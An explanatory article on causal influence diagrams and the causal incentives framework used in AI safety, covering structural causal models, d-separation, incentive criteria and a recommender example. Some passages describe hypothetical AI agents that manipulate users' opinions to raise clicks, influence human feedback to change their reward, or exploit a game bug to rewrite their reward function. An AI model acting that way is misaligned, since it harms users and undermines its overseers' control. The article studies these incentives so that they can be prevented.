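# Causal influence diagrams and the causal incentives framework for agent safety

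## Causal models, influence diagrams and the idea of an incentive

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of causes and effects in which some nodes stand for an agent's decisions and others for the quantities that its training rewards. Researchers use CIDs to work out which variables a machine learning system would benefit from learning about, controlling or tampering with, often before training begins. The method combines the influence diagram, which decision analysts developed in the 1970s, with the causal model, whose modern form owes most to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Much of the work comes from the Causal Incentives Working Group, which Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind and Ryan Carey of Oxford founded.

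The standard example is a content recommender. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) describes an algorithm that picks posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts may also change the user's opinions, which may in turn change what the user clicks. The designers want the algorithm to show posts that suit the user's interests, not polarising posts that make the user easier to predict. A CID is meant to show whether the training setup rewards the algorithm for making the user more predictable in this way.

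### Causes, interventions and counterfactuals

The fuller version of the example has five variables. The platform builds a statistical model of the user's initial opinions, and the recommender uses that model to choose posts. The posts and the initial opinions together shape the user's later opinions. Clicks depend on both the posts and the later opinions. Drawing an arrow for each of these direct influences gives a causal graph. The graph is directed because each arrow runs from cause to effect, and acyclic because no chain of arrows leads back to its own start.

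Under the definition in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, a conference tutorial by Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), A causes B if changing A from outside the system would also change B. A is a *direct* cause, relative to a chosen set of variables, if changing A would still change B with all the other variables in the set held fixed. The choice of variables matters a good deal. If an analyst leaves the user's later opinions out of the diagram, the arrow from posts to clicks covers both the direct effect and the effect through opinions, so the analyst can no longer use the diagram to ask about manipulation.

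An *intervention* sets a variable, or replaces the rule that produces it, from outside the system. Suppose the platform's logs show that people who see political posts hold stronger political opinions. The posts may have strengthened their opinions, or the recommender may have sent political posts to people who already held strong opinions. An engineer can find out which by overriding the recommender and showing political posts to one random group and apolitical posts to another. This removes the arrow from the user model to the posts, so any difference in opinion between the groups comes from the posts. Pearl writes *do*(D = d) for an intervention that fixes the posts D at the value d. A *soft* intervention changes the rule without fixing the value, such as showing the newest posts first.

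A graph records which variables feed into which, but not how. A structural causal model (SCM) supplies the rest. In the definition that Everitt and colleagues take from Pearl, an SCM is a tuple $\langle \mathcal{E}, V, F, P \rangle$. Here $V$ is the set of variables in the model, $\mathcal{E}$ contains one random term for each of them, $F$ contains one function for each of them, and $P$ is a probability distribution under which the random terms are independent of one another. For a cut-down recommender with only posts $D$, opinion $O$ and clicks $U$, two of the functions are

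$$O = f_O(D, \varepsilon_O), \qquad U = f_U(D, O, \varepsilon_U),$$

and a third produces $D$. All the chance in the model sits in the $\varepsilon$ terms, which stand for whatever the modeller left out, such as the user's mood that day. Given their values, everything else follows. The intervention *do*(D = d) now has an exact meaning: delete the function for $D$, put the constant $d$ in its place, and leave the other functions alone.

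Because the random terms must be independent, the modeller has to add a node for any factor that affects two variables at once, such as an election campaign that changes both opinions and clicks, even if nobody can observe it. People also rarely know the functions in an SCM. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the SCM contains the full quantitative mechanisms, while the diagram shows only which inputs each mechanism may use. Many SCMs therefore share one diagram, and an analyst who has only the diagram can be certain only of what holds in all of them.

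SCMs can also be used to answer *counterfactual* questions, about what would have happened to the same individual under other circumstances. For example, if a user saw a political post, grew angrier and clicked, would the same user have grown angrier after an apolitical post? To find out, we first use what happened to infer which values the random terms probably had. We then replace the function for $D$ with "apolitical" and run the equations again with the same random terms. $O_d$ denotes the resulting opinion.

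A *nested* counterfactual feeds one hypothetical value into another. The quantity $U_{O_d}$ is the number of clicks if the user sees the post the recommender would show anyway, but holds the opinion that the alternative post $d$ would have produced. Formally, $U_{O_d}(\varepsilon) = U_o(\varepsilon)$ where $o = O_d(\varepsilon)$. The change of post therefore affects clicks only through the user's opinion. No experiment on a single user could produce this combination, since the user would have to react to one post while holding the opinion produced by another, so the number has to be computed from the equations. It is still useful to a worried designer because it isolates the gain in clicks that comes from changing the user's opinion.

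### d-separation

Influence runs only forwards along the arrows, but information runs both ways, as Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. For example, posts affect clicks, and clicks are also evidence about which posts the user saw. To work out what a system could usefully observe, an analyst traces information through the graph using a rule called *d-separation*. A set of observed variables d-separates two others when it blocks every path between them, whichever way the arrows on the path point.

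Whether a path is blocked depends on the shape of the graph at each node along it. In a chain, observing the middle node blocks the path. The user's original opinions affect the posts only through the platform's model, so anyone who knows the contents of the model learns nothing more about the posts from the opinions themselves. A fork works the same way. The original opinions are a common source of the platform's model and of the user's later opinions, and observing them closes the path that runs through them. (A second path, from the model through the posts to the later opinions, stays open until the analyst observes the posts as well.)

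A collider, a variable where two arrows meet, does the opposite: it blocks the path until someone observes the collider or one of its effects. The later opinions are a collider, with one arrow from the posts and one from the original opinions. Among users who look the same to the platform's model, the posts carry no information about the original opinions. But if one of these users saw only apolitical posts and still ended up with strong political views, that user probably had them at the start.

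Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, state that if a set of observed variables d-separates two others, those two are independent given the set, whatever probabilities the modeller puts into the graph. If the set does not d-separate them, at least one choice of probabilities makes them dependent given the set. The graph alone can therefore rule out a dependence, but can only show that one is possible. Likewise, the graphical criteria for incentives can rule out an incentive, but can only show that one is possible.

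### Influence diagrams as advice

Influence diagrams began as a tool for helping people make decisions. *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams* (Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, 2011) traces their first use to 1973, when the Decision Analysis Group at Stanford Research Institute worked for the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The group modelled political conflicts in the Persian Gulf to judge whether intelligence work there deserved more resources. A member named Miller invented the notation, and Ronald Howard came up with the name. A conventional decision tree needs a branch for every sequence of events, and according to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, the region had too many scenarios for that. The group also found that the new diagrams helped analysts, experts and policy makers talk to one another. The central idea of Howard and James Matheson's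 founding paper, *Influence Diagrams* (reprinted 2005), is that the diagram is a formal description that a computer can process and that people without technical training can read.

Howard had already defined the value of information, the quantity that the Gulf project set out to measure, in 1966. Ross Shachter, who published the first algorithm for solving influence diagrams, illustrates it in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* with a traveller who has seen a forecast but must choose a holiday activity before knowing the weather. An arrow from the forecast to the choice shows that she sees the forecast first. Deleting that arrow and solving the diagram again lowers her expected satisfaction by the amount the forecast is worth to her. Adding an arrow from the weather itself to the choice raises her expected satisfaction by the amount she should pay a clairvoyant,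 which is also the most that any information about the weather could be worth. Extra information cannot leave her worse off, since she is free to ignore it.

These diagrams were not, in general, causal. Shachter shows why with the example of a fuel tank and its gauge. One can draw the arrow from tank to gauge or from gauge to tank, and with suitable probabilities both diagrams fit the same observations. The difference matters only when someone intervenes, since filling the tank moves the needle but pushing the needle does not fill the tank. In 1994, David Heckerman and Shachter's *A Decision-Based View of Causality* introduced a special class of influence diagrams under the name "causal influence diagrams". A year later, their *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* judged ordinary influence diagrams inadequate for representing causes but adequate for making decisions.

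In *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives* (2005), Pearl argues that the original influence diagrams lacked formal foundations for tasks such as reading off independencies, and that artificial intelligence researchers working on automated reasoning therefore turned to Bayesian networks, which have only chance nodes. Two later works reconnected this research with influence diagrams.

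In 2002, the statistician Philip Dawid used influence diagrams to express causal claims. *Stochastic Mechanistic Interaction* (2013) describes his extension as adding a decision node for each variable that someone might manipulate, to indicate whether the variable takes its natural course or is set from outside. Dawid also described a "functional" influence diagram, which uses deterministic functions and random terms in place of probability tables. In 2003, Daphne Koller and Brian Milch assigned decisions and utilities to several agents within one graph, which gave games a compact form. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, call this the first synthesis of Pearl's causality with game theory.

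### From advising a person to predicting a system

A decision analyst uses an influence diagram to represent a client's problem and compute what she should do. Between 2019 and 2021, Everitt, Carey and their co-authors applied these diagrams to machine learning systems. In the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues "invert the perspective" by treating the system as the decision-maker and its training objective as the utility. The person using the diagram is now an outsider who wants to foresee what the system will do. The calculation that gives the value of a forecast to a traveller now measures what a recommender would gain by finding something out about its users.

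The arithmetic hardly changes, but the best policy is now a prediction about software instead of a recommendation to a client. The recommendation remains good advice even if the client ignores it, whereas the prediction is only as good as the assumption that training gets close to that policy. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that incentive analysis predicts behaviour imperfectly. It does so without implementation details by assuming that the agent is "smart enough" to do what serves its goals.

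The new use also needed stricter diagrams. A CID is a directed acyclic graph $\mathcal{G}$ whose nodes are chance nodes $X$, decision nodes $D$ or utility nodes $U$. Every arrow represents cause and effect, and no arrow leaves a utility node. An arrow into a decision, called an *information link*, shows what the agent observes when it decides. In the recommender's CID, the choice of posts is the decision, clicks are the utility, and the other three variables are chance nodes. The only information link runs from the platform's model of the user to the posts, so the recommender never sees the user's opinions directly.

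Heckerman and Shachter required causal arrows only downstream of the decision, which is enough for a client who wants to know the consequences of her own choices. An outsider may also want to know whether the recommender would choose different posts if the user's original opinions were different. That question concerns a cause upstream of the decision, and Everitt and colleagues show that most of their incentive concepts require causal arrows there too. The exception is value of information, which doesn't require any of the arrows to be causal.

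Numbers enter through the structural causal influence model (SCIM, pronounced "skim"), which Carey and colleagues introduced in 2020 and which the 2021 paper traces to Dawid's functional diagram. A SCIM $\mathcal{M}$ has four parts:

- a CID, $\mathcal{G}$, whose variables each have finitely many possible values, with real numbers as the values of the utility nodes;
- a set $\mathcal{E}$ of random terms, one for each variable;
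- a set $F$ of functions, one for every variable except the decisions, each giving the variable's value from its direct causes and its random term;
- a probability distribution, $P$, that makes the random terms independent.

A SCIM is an SCM that leaves the agent's decision rule unspecified. The modeller specifies how opinions respond to posts and how clicks respond to both, but not how the recommender picks posts. A *policy* $\pi$ supplies the missing rule. It is a function from what the agent observes, plus a random term in case the agent randomises, to a decision. Adding a policy gives an ordinary SCM, $\mathcal{M}_\pi$, in which interventions and counterfactuals work as before. An *optimal* policy maximises the expected sum of the utility nodes.

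The 2021 definitions of incentives cover models with a single decision, but that decision can represent a prediction in supervised learning or the choice of an entire strategy for a task with many steps.

### What an incentive is, and what it is not

In this literature, an incentive is a property of the optimal policies in a given setup. The tutorial by Carey and colleagues illustrates this with fairness. To audit a finished model, one picks a measure of unfairness and checks whether the model is unfair by that measure. A training procedure incentivises unfairness if *every* optimal predictor would be unfair by that measure. The exact definition of an incentive depends on whether the question is what an agent would gain by observing, what it must respond to or what it could benefit from controlling, but all the definitions rely on the best achievable performance and the policies that achieve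 it. Incentives may therefore change when the objective, the observations or the environment changes.

The framework does not attribute feelings or desires to software. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes variables that an agent "wants" to influence, but it puts the word in quotation marks, and its formal definition uses only policies and expected utility. The diagram does treat the system as pursuing a goal. This is a substantive assumption about how the system's behaviour fits an objective, and it can be wrong.

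Incentives also differ from observed behaviour, and either can occur without the other. A weakly trained recommender may never discover that angry users click more, and so never manipulate them, even though the incentive exists. Everitt, Fox and colleagues treat incentives as one of several influences on behaviour, alongside limits on computation, the choice of learning algorithm and the interface between agent and environment. Opinions can also shift without an incentive. If clicks did not depend on users' opinions, the posts that get the most clicks might still shift those opinions, and every optimal policy might shift them the same way. Under the 2021 definition, the agent would have no incentive to control opinions in that case, because the shift would be a side effect that does not increase clicks. Removing an incentive to manipulate therefore does not show that the system will leave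 users unchanged.

Unlike the full model, the graph alone can show only whether some choice of functions would produce a certain incentive, not how strong the incentive is. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the analyst must know the causal structure beforehand and that diagrams are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time. They expect the need for causal knowledge to be less of an obstacle here than elsewhere in science, because much of the structure follows from design choices. An engineer knows what the recommender receives as input and what it earns reward for, but can't tell from the design whether a post changes a reader's politics.

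The value of these diagrams to AI safety depends on two things. The first is what an analyst can conclude from them: which claims about a system follow from the drawing, which need numbers or experiments, and how well the predictions match trained systems. The second is whether separate research groups can use them to build on one another's work, as Howard and Matheson's analysts and policy makers once did around a single sheet of paper. There are signs of wider use. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses CIDs to state the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, and Benthall and Lujan extend SCIMs to the economics of computing systems. But Benthall is also on the working group's own 2023 list of members, so that extension is little evidence of use beyond the people who developed the framework.

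## Drawing the diagram of a training setup

An analyst draws a CID in five steps: list the variables, mark the decisions and utilities, draw the causal arrows, draw the information links, and check that someone could measure each variable and change it independently of the others. Much of the practical advice comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which is mainly about detecting agents by experiment.

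### Nodes and arrows

A variable belongs on the list if the agent could use it as a means of influence or if it matters in its own right. In the recommender, the posts and the user's opinions both qualify. Each variable's values must cover every possible outcome without overlapping. No value of one variable may logically exclude a value of another. For example, the analyst can't have one node for the number of clicks and another for whether the user clicked at all, because five clicks in the first would rule out "no" in the second.

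Decisions and utilities are easy to mark in the recommender, but harder to mark in a system with several learned parts. Many reinforcement learning systems pair an *actor*, which picks actions, with a *critic*, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. In 2019, Paul Christiano questioned incentive analysis because a seemingly reasonable diagram of this design treats only the critic as an agent, with accurate prediction as its utility. That diagram wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence its environment or its reward. Kenton and colleagues get the expected answer from a coarser diagram that shows the whole system as one agent. A finer diagram needs two agents, and the single-agent definitions of incentives don't apply to it.

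A node's type also depends on which other variables are on the list. The user's later opinions influence clicks, so if the analyst leaves out clicks, those opinions will look like the recommender's goal when they are only a means of getting clicks.

The analyst next draws the causal arrows, which can be tested by imagining interventions, and then the information links. Analysts can easily confuse what the system observes when it acts with what it has adapted to during training. Kenton and colleagues give the example of an earlier paper on agents whose actions a human may override. Its diagram had an information link from the override to the agent's policy. A reader could think the agent sees each override before acting, but training had only fitted the policy to the way overrides usually work. Kenton and colleagues recommend deciding whether each node stands for a single outcome or for the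 rule that produces such outcomes.

After the final check, the analyst may need to revise the list. In *Understanding Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues recount that Heckerman and Shachter objected to Pearl by asking what it means to intervene and change someone's sex. An analyst studying a hiring algorithm could replace "sex" with "the sex stated on the application form", which anyone can read and alter. This narrows the question, because changing the form doesn't change the rest of the applicant's life.

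### Why the arrows must be causal

A diagram can fit all the data a system produces and still give the wrong incentives. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* shows this with two models of a decision $D$, a variable $X$ and a utility $U$:

$$X = D,\ \ U = X + D \qquad\text{and}\qquad X = D,\ \ U = 2D.$$

For the recommender, let $D$ be 1 if the user sees a political post and 0 otherwise, let $X$ be 1 if the user gets angry and 0 otherwise, and let $U$ be the number of clicks. In the first model, the post causes one click directly and the anger causes another. In the second, the post causes both clicks directly and the anger has no effect on clicks. Under either model, the user gets angry and clicks twice after every political post, and otherwise stays calm and doesn't click. This is true for every policy the recommender could follow, so no amount of logged data can distinguish the models.

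The best policy in both models is to show the political post. We can test whether the anger helps by keeping the post political but giving the user the mood that an apolitical post would have produced. In the first model, clicks fall from 2 to $0 + 1 = 1$, so the recommender has an *instrumental control incentive* on anger, meaning that its decision can change expected utility through anger. In the second model, clicks stay at 2, so the incentive is absent. An analyst who leaves out the arrow from $X$ to $U$ when the first model is correct would approve a recommender that gets more clicks by making people angry.

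Heckerman and Shachter's weaker condition doesn't rule out this mistake, because it requires only that everything the decision affects be downstream of it, which is true in both diagrams. Everitt and colleagues give a second example, in which two variables upstream of the decision always match because one sets the other. Reversing the arrow between them leaves every probability unchanged, but it changes whether the agent can have an incentive to respond to one of them. Carey and colleagues cite a more general argument by Miller and co-authors (2019) that inferring incentives requires causal assumptions.

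### Reinforcement learning and two safety proposals

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. Its diagram has three nodes for each time step: the state of the environment, the agent's action and the reward. Each state has an arrow into the reward for that step and an information link into the action. The state and the action both have arrows into the next state. This pattern repeats for as many steps as the analyst needs. Earlier states need no links to the action, because the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future.

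This diagram applies when the agent already knows how its environment works. If it doesn't, the analyst adds one node for the unknown facts about how states change, with arrows into the states, and another for the unknown facts about what earns reward, with arrows into the rewards. The agent then needs information links from past states, actions and rewards, because they are evidence about the two hidden nodes. If the agent sees only part of the environment, say through a camera, the analyst replaces the information links from the states with links from what the camera shows.

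*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar, Krakovna and Legg, 2019) builds on this diagram to compare proposals for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. Two of the proposals have the agent learn what a person wants, but they are hard to compare because their original papers use different concepts and assumptions.

In *reward modelling*, people give feedback on the agent's behaviour, and a learned model converts the feedback into rewards. The diagram gains a node for human preferences, which the agent cannot see, and a feedback node for each step. The feedback depends on the preferences and on what has happened so far, and the rewards depend on the feedback.

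In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), the person and the agent act in the same environment and maximise the same rewards, but only the person knows what earns them. The diagram has a node at each step for the person's action, which the agent observes and which affects the next state. The person's preferences have arrows directly into the rewards.

The two proposals look closely related in the diagrams, with the person's actions in CIRL playing the role of the feedback in reward modelling. The main difference is that in reward modelling the person's preferences affect the rewards only through the feedback, so an agent that influenced the feedback could change what it gets rewarded for. In CIRL the true preferences determine the rewards directly, so the agent has no such route. But the agent never sees those rewards, and may still be unsure at the end how well it did. The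 direct arrow is also a strong assumption, because no engineer can build a person's true preferences into a machine. The diagrams show this difference, but they don't show which proposal is safer in practice.

Sometimes a single arrow in the diagram represents the safety problem. In ordinary supervised learning, the system's answer has no effect on the correct answer. But if traders act on a system's stock predictions, the analyst must add an arrow from the prediction to the state of the world. In that case, the system could score well by predicting a bankruptcy that its prediction causes.

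Everitt and his co-authors omitted the reward model to keep the diagram simple, but they had to include the person's preferences because these are a common cause of the feedback at different steps. One proposal, Eric Drexler's *comprehensive AI services*, did not fit the diagrams well. It uses many narrow services to do the work of a single general agent. An analyst can draw each service as an agent, but the system as a whole does not naturally look like one.

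### The designer's model or the agent's

Supervised learning also shows why it matters whose model the diagram represents. The system's answers do not affect the labels during training. They may do so after deployment, but according to *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, the system keeps acting as if they did not. The analyst should draw the training setup to predict what such a system will do, but predicting the consequences requires a diagram of the world in which people use the system.

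In *Understanding Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that incentives often depend as much on the agent's beliefs as on reality. An ordinary CID does not represent beliefs separately. It assumes the agent already "knows" its situation, either because its designers built the algorithm for that situation or because earlier training prepared it. An existing extension, *networks of influence diagrams*, adds nodes for beliefs, but the 2019 paper leaves incentive analysis in such networks to future work.

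The designer's beliefs may be wrong too. Someone found a sequence of button presses that makes a Super Mario game run arbitrary code, which an agent could in principle use to rewrite its own reward function. Few designers would think to draw an arrow from the controller to the reward function. Everitt and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis for several possible structures when the true one is uncertain. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but it only covers arrows that somebody has thought of.

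### Drawing a diagram in Python

The Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* is a Python library for building and analysing these diagrams. The first of the two models above takes a few lines:

```python
import pycid

cid = pycid.CID(
    [("D", "X"), ("D", "U"), ("X", "U")],
    decisions=["D"],
    utilities=["U"],
)
cid.add_cpds(D=[0, 1], X=lambda D: D, U=lambda X, D: X + D)
cid.draw()
```

The list of pairs defines the arrows, and `add_cpds` sets the decision's options and the functions for the other variables. Deleting the pair `("X", "U")` and changing the last function to `lambda D: 2 * D` gives the second model. The library can compute optimal policies, simulate interventions and check the graphical criteria for incentives, though its incentive methods work only on diagrams with a single decision.

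PyCID is still available, but its development appears to have stopped. GitPedia's *Pycid*, a project page updated in May 2026, lists version 0.8.2 from September 2023 as the latest release. As of August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, showed 14 open issues and no later changes to the code. But pgmpy, a library PyCID depends on, had reached version 1.1.2 by April 2026, according to PyPI (2026), the Python package index. New users may therefore need to install an older version of pgmpy. For published figures, the Causal Incentives project also offers a LaTeX drawing package.

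### Does the utility node show what the system pursues?

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reward reshapes a network during training by reinforcing whatever computations led to it, and that the trained system need not represent reward or seek it. If he is right, a utility node labelled "clicks" correctly describes the training signal but may be wrong about the trained system.

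*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* had already conceded part of this in 2019, calling the agent's utility "a kind of fiction". A system with fixed parameters receives no reward after deployment, but its designers can still predict its behaviour if it acts as though it were maximising its training reward. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*, which means treating something as rationally pursuing a goal because doing so predicts its behaviour well.

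I find no fault in this reply for a system that acts as if it valued clicks without representing them.

The reply does not cover goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns to pursue something other than clicks that coincided with them during training. The utility node would then be wrong, and any incentives that depend on it might be wrong too.

Kenton and colleagues generally treat the training process, rather than the finished policy, as the agent, because only the training process would produce different behaviour if actions had different consequences. On this reading, a CID shows what training favours, and experiments are needed to find out whether a particular trained system behaves accordingly.

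### What do the variables refer to?

The definition of a CID doesn't specify what a node refers to in the world. Two analysts could draw the same arrows to and from a node for "user opinion" and still mean different things by it, if one measures opinion with a survey and the other infers it from browsing history. An advanced AI system might also divide up the world in ways that no person would.

Defenders of causal modelling can reply that choosing the variables means choosing a frame of reference. Once everyone agrees how to measure and set each variable, whether changing one changes another is a matter of fact that doesn't depend on who runs the experiment. Ordinary language has the same problem with reference, and people manage to use it. This is a good defence of causal diagrams as a way for people to describe AI systems, provided the analyst specifies how to measure and set each variable.

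Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks, and concluded from the diagram that it would then have no incentive to influence opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the predictions come from. If the platform trains the model on past click data, the predictions may reflect how posts change people's opinions, and the recommender may still learn to exploit those changes. The conclusion holds if the model predicts how the *original* user would respond to each post. Everitt and colleagues stated this requirement in their text, but the same diagram fits both cases.

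Kenton and colleagues write that the example "casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis". They propose trusting the analysis only when the rules that produce the chance and utility variables do not depend on other rules in the model. For the recommender, that means finding out how the platform built its click predictor before inferring any incentives from the diagram.

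## Reading incentives off the diagram

An analyst can use a finished CID to ask what the system would gain by observing or controlling a variable, and whether the system's best behaviour depends on that variable. Everitt and colleagues give each question an exact definition and a graphical criterion that can be checked from the arrows alone. Their criteria cover diagrams with one decision.

The definitions compare expected utilities. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the sum of the utility nodes, and let $\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$ be the highest expected utility that any policy can achieve in the model $\mathcal{M}$.

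### What the agent would gain by observing

An observation $X$ is *material* if the agent does worse without it:

$$\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}) < \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}),$$

where $\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}$ is the same model without the information link from $X$ to the decision $D$. *Value of information* extends this to variables that the agent does not observe. The analyst adds the missing link and asks whether $X$ is material in the new model. As a quantity, the value of information is

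$$\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \to D}) - \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}).$$

Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), gives the example of a player who earns one point for correctly guessing how a fair coin has landed. Seeing the coin raises the player's expected score from 0.5 to 1, so seeing it is worth 0.5 points. The definition covers only variables that are not downstream of the decision, because a link from a downstream variable back to the decision would create a loop.

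The graphical criterion uses d-separation. Write $\mathbf{Pa}^D$ for the agent's observations and $\mathbf{U}^D$ for the utility nodes downstream of the decision. After adding the link from $X$ if necessary, the analyst checks whether

$$X \perp \mathbf{U}^D \mid (\mathbf{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}.$$

If so, $X$ has no value of information in any model with that graph, because given the agent's decision and its other observations, $X$ provides no further information about any utility the agent can still affect. An observation that meets this condition is *nonrequisite*, and any other observation is *requisite*.

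Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations gives the *minimal reduction* of the diagram, $\mathcal{G}^{min}$. At least one optimal policy uses only the links that remain. If an agent with an optimal policy instead acts as if the nonrequisite observations always had one fixed value that they can take, its expected utility stays the same, because those observations provide no information about utility beyond what the requisite ones provide. The reduction also makes optimal policies easier to find, because there are fewer policies to search. An agent with one yes-or-no observation and two options has four deterministic rules to choose from, but only two if it can ignore the observation.

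### What the agent responds to

A variable can have value of information without influencing an agent's behaviour. Carey and colleagues give the example of a pilot whose altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. The pilot would still benefit from knowing the plane's altitude, but the altitude cannot influence what the pilot does.

They introduced the *response incentive* for this reason. A policy responds to $X$ if, for some value $x$ and some setting $\varepsilon$ of the random terms, setting $X$ to $x$ would change the decision:

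$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon).$$

There is a response incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy responds to $X$. The agent need not observe $X$ directly. In the recommender, for example, the user's original opinions can influence the choice of posts through the platform's model of the user.

A graph permits a response incentive on $X$ exactly when its minimal reduction contains a directed path from $X$ to $D$. This means that $X$ must be able to influence the decision by some route, and the information carried along that route must be useful to the agent. Whether the incentive is desirable depends on the variable. Designers want every optimal policy to respond to an instruction to stop, but not to an applicant's race.

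This criterion never wrongly rules out a response incentive. To see why, suppose the minimal reduction has no directed path from $X$ to $D$. Some optimal policy uses only the requisite observations, and under that policy changing $X$ cannot affect the decision, so $D_x(\varepsilon) = D(\varepsilon)$ for every $x$ and $\varepsilon$. A response incentive requires every optimal policy to respond to $X$, so there is no response incentive on $X$.

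### What the agent would gain by controlling

A variable has *value of control* if the agent could do better by choosing the rule that produces it:

$$\max_{g^X} \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{g^X}) > \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}).$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_{g^X}$ is the model with the rule for $X$ replaced by $g^X$, which may use only $X$'s existing direct causes and its random term. The player who can't see the coin would gain 0.5 if allowed to place it heads up. A graph permits value of control exactly when the minimal reduction has a directed path from $X$ to a utility node.

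Value of control ignores whether the agent has any means of control. A chess program would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, as Carey and colleagues note, even if no move could bring it about. The *instrumental control incentive* adds the missing requirement. It exists on $X$ in a situation $\mathbf{pa}^D$ (the values the agent observes) if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative decision $d$ gives

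$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U} - \mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,] \neq 0.$$

The nested counterfactual $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the utility when the agent follows its policy but $X$ takes the value it would have had under decision $d$. If giving $X$ that value changes expected utility, the agent's influence on $X$ matters to how well it does. The graph permits an incentive to influence $X$ exactly when it has a directed path $D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U$. The original diagram suffices here, because a directed path that starts at the only decision never includes a link into that decision.

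These criteria give different answers for the variables in the recommender's full diagram:

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | possible | possible | possible | ruled out |
| Platform's model of the user | possible | possible | possible | ruled out |
| Later opinions | not defined | ruled out | possible | possible |
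| Clicks | not defined | not defined | possible | possible |

The recommender could get more clicks if it could choose its users' original opinions, but the posts come too late to affect them. Only the later opinions and the clicks are both useful for it to control and possible for it to affect.

None of this covers side effects, so Carey's thesis adds an *impact incentive*, which exists if every optimal policy moves a variable by more than some threshold from where a chosen baseline policy would leave it. A graph allows this incentive whenever the decision has directed paths to both the variable and a utility node, even if the variable has no effect on utility.

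### What it means for a criterion to be complete

A graphical criterion is *sound* if it rules out an incentive only when no model with that graph has it. It is *complete* if it rules out every incentive that no model with that graph has. So when a complete criterion fails to rule out an incentive, at least one model with that graph has the incentive, but the model that describes the analyst's system may not.

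Everitt and colleagues proved that their four criteria are sound and complete for single decisions. Earlier authors had proved the test for value of information sound, but a 1999 attempt to prove it complete contained an error. Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim independently found a correct proof in 2020. The completeness of d-separation was not enough to prove this, because it only guarantees a model in which utility depends on the observation, and that dependence might not change the best achievable result.

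The proof instead constructs a model in which the observation is indispensable. The hard case is an observation connected to utility only through a collider. Take two fair coins, $S_0$ and $S_1$, each worth $+1$ or $-1$. The agent has two observations:

$$W = S_0, \qquad O = S_0 \cdot S_1.$$

$W$ shows the first coin, and $O$ shows only whether the two coins match. The utility is $U = S_1 \cdot D$, so the agent earns 1 for naming the second coin correctly and loses 1 otherwise. Neither observation alone gives any information about the second coin, but together they determine it, because $W \cdot O = S_0^2 \cdot S_1 = S_1$. The agent therefore earns 1 with both observations and has an expected utility of 0 without $W$. Every optimal policy must use $W$, so $W$ has value of information and a response incentive. For larger graphs, the proof repeats this construction at every collider on the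 path, copies values along the other arrows it needs, and sets all remaining variables to zero.

A real recommender is unlikely to resemble this model. The model shows that no criterion based only on these arrows could rule out the incentive, but it isn't evidence that the incentive is common. Carey wrote in 2024 that it was unknown how often an incentive exists when the graph permits it. He suggested adapting the known result that variables are dependent in almost all models if they are not d-separated.

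### Race and gender in a grade predictor

Everitt and colleagues use the response incentive to study a university that predicts applicants' grades. In their hypothetical cohort, race influences which high school a student attends, the school influences the quality of their education, and that quality influences their grade. Gender influences none of these. The predictor's inputs are high school and gender, and its utility is the accuracy of its prediction.

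Gender is nonrequisite because its only arrow goes into the prediction. The high school is requisite because it carries information about the grade. The minimal reduction therefore removes the link from gender to the prediction but keeps the path from race through the high school to the prediction, so a response incentive is possible on race but not on gender.

This matters for *counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner and co-authors defined in 2017. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to a sensitive attribute $A$ if, for every decision $d$, every set of observations $\mathbf{pa}^D$ and all values $a$ and $a'$ of the attribute,

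$$\Pr_\pi(D_{a'} = d \mid \mathbf{pa}^D, a) = \Pr_\pi(D = d \mid \mathbf{pa}^D, a).$$

Under this condition, changing an applicant's race, and everything that would have followed from it, does not change the chance of any given prediction. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies in a model violate the condition if and only if the attribute has a response incentive.

Kusner's graphical test checks only whether the attribute is upstream of the decision. Race and gender are both upstream, so a badly trained predictor could be unfair on either. The response incentive criterion is narrower. It shows that a predictor does not need to discriminate by gender to be accurate, but may need to treat applicants differently by race.

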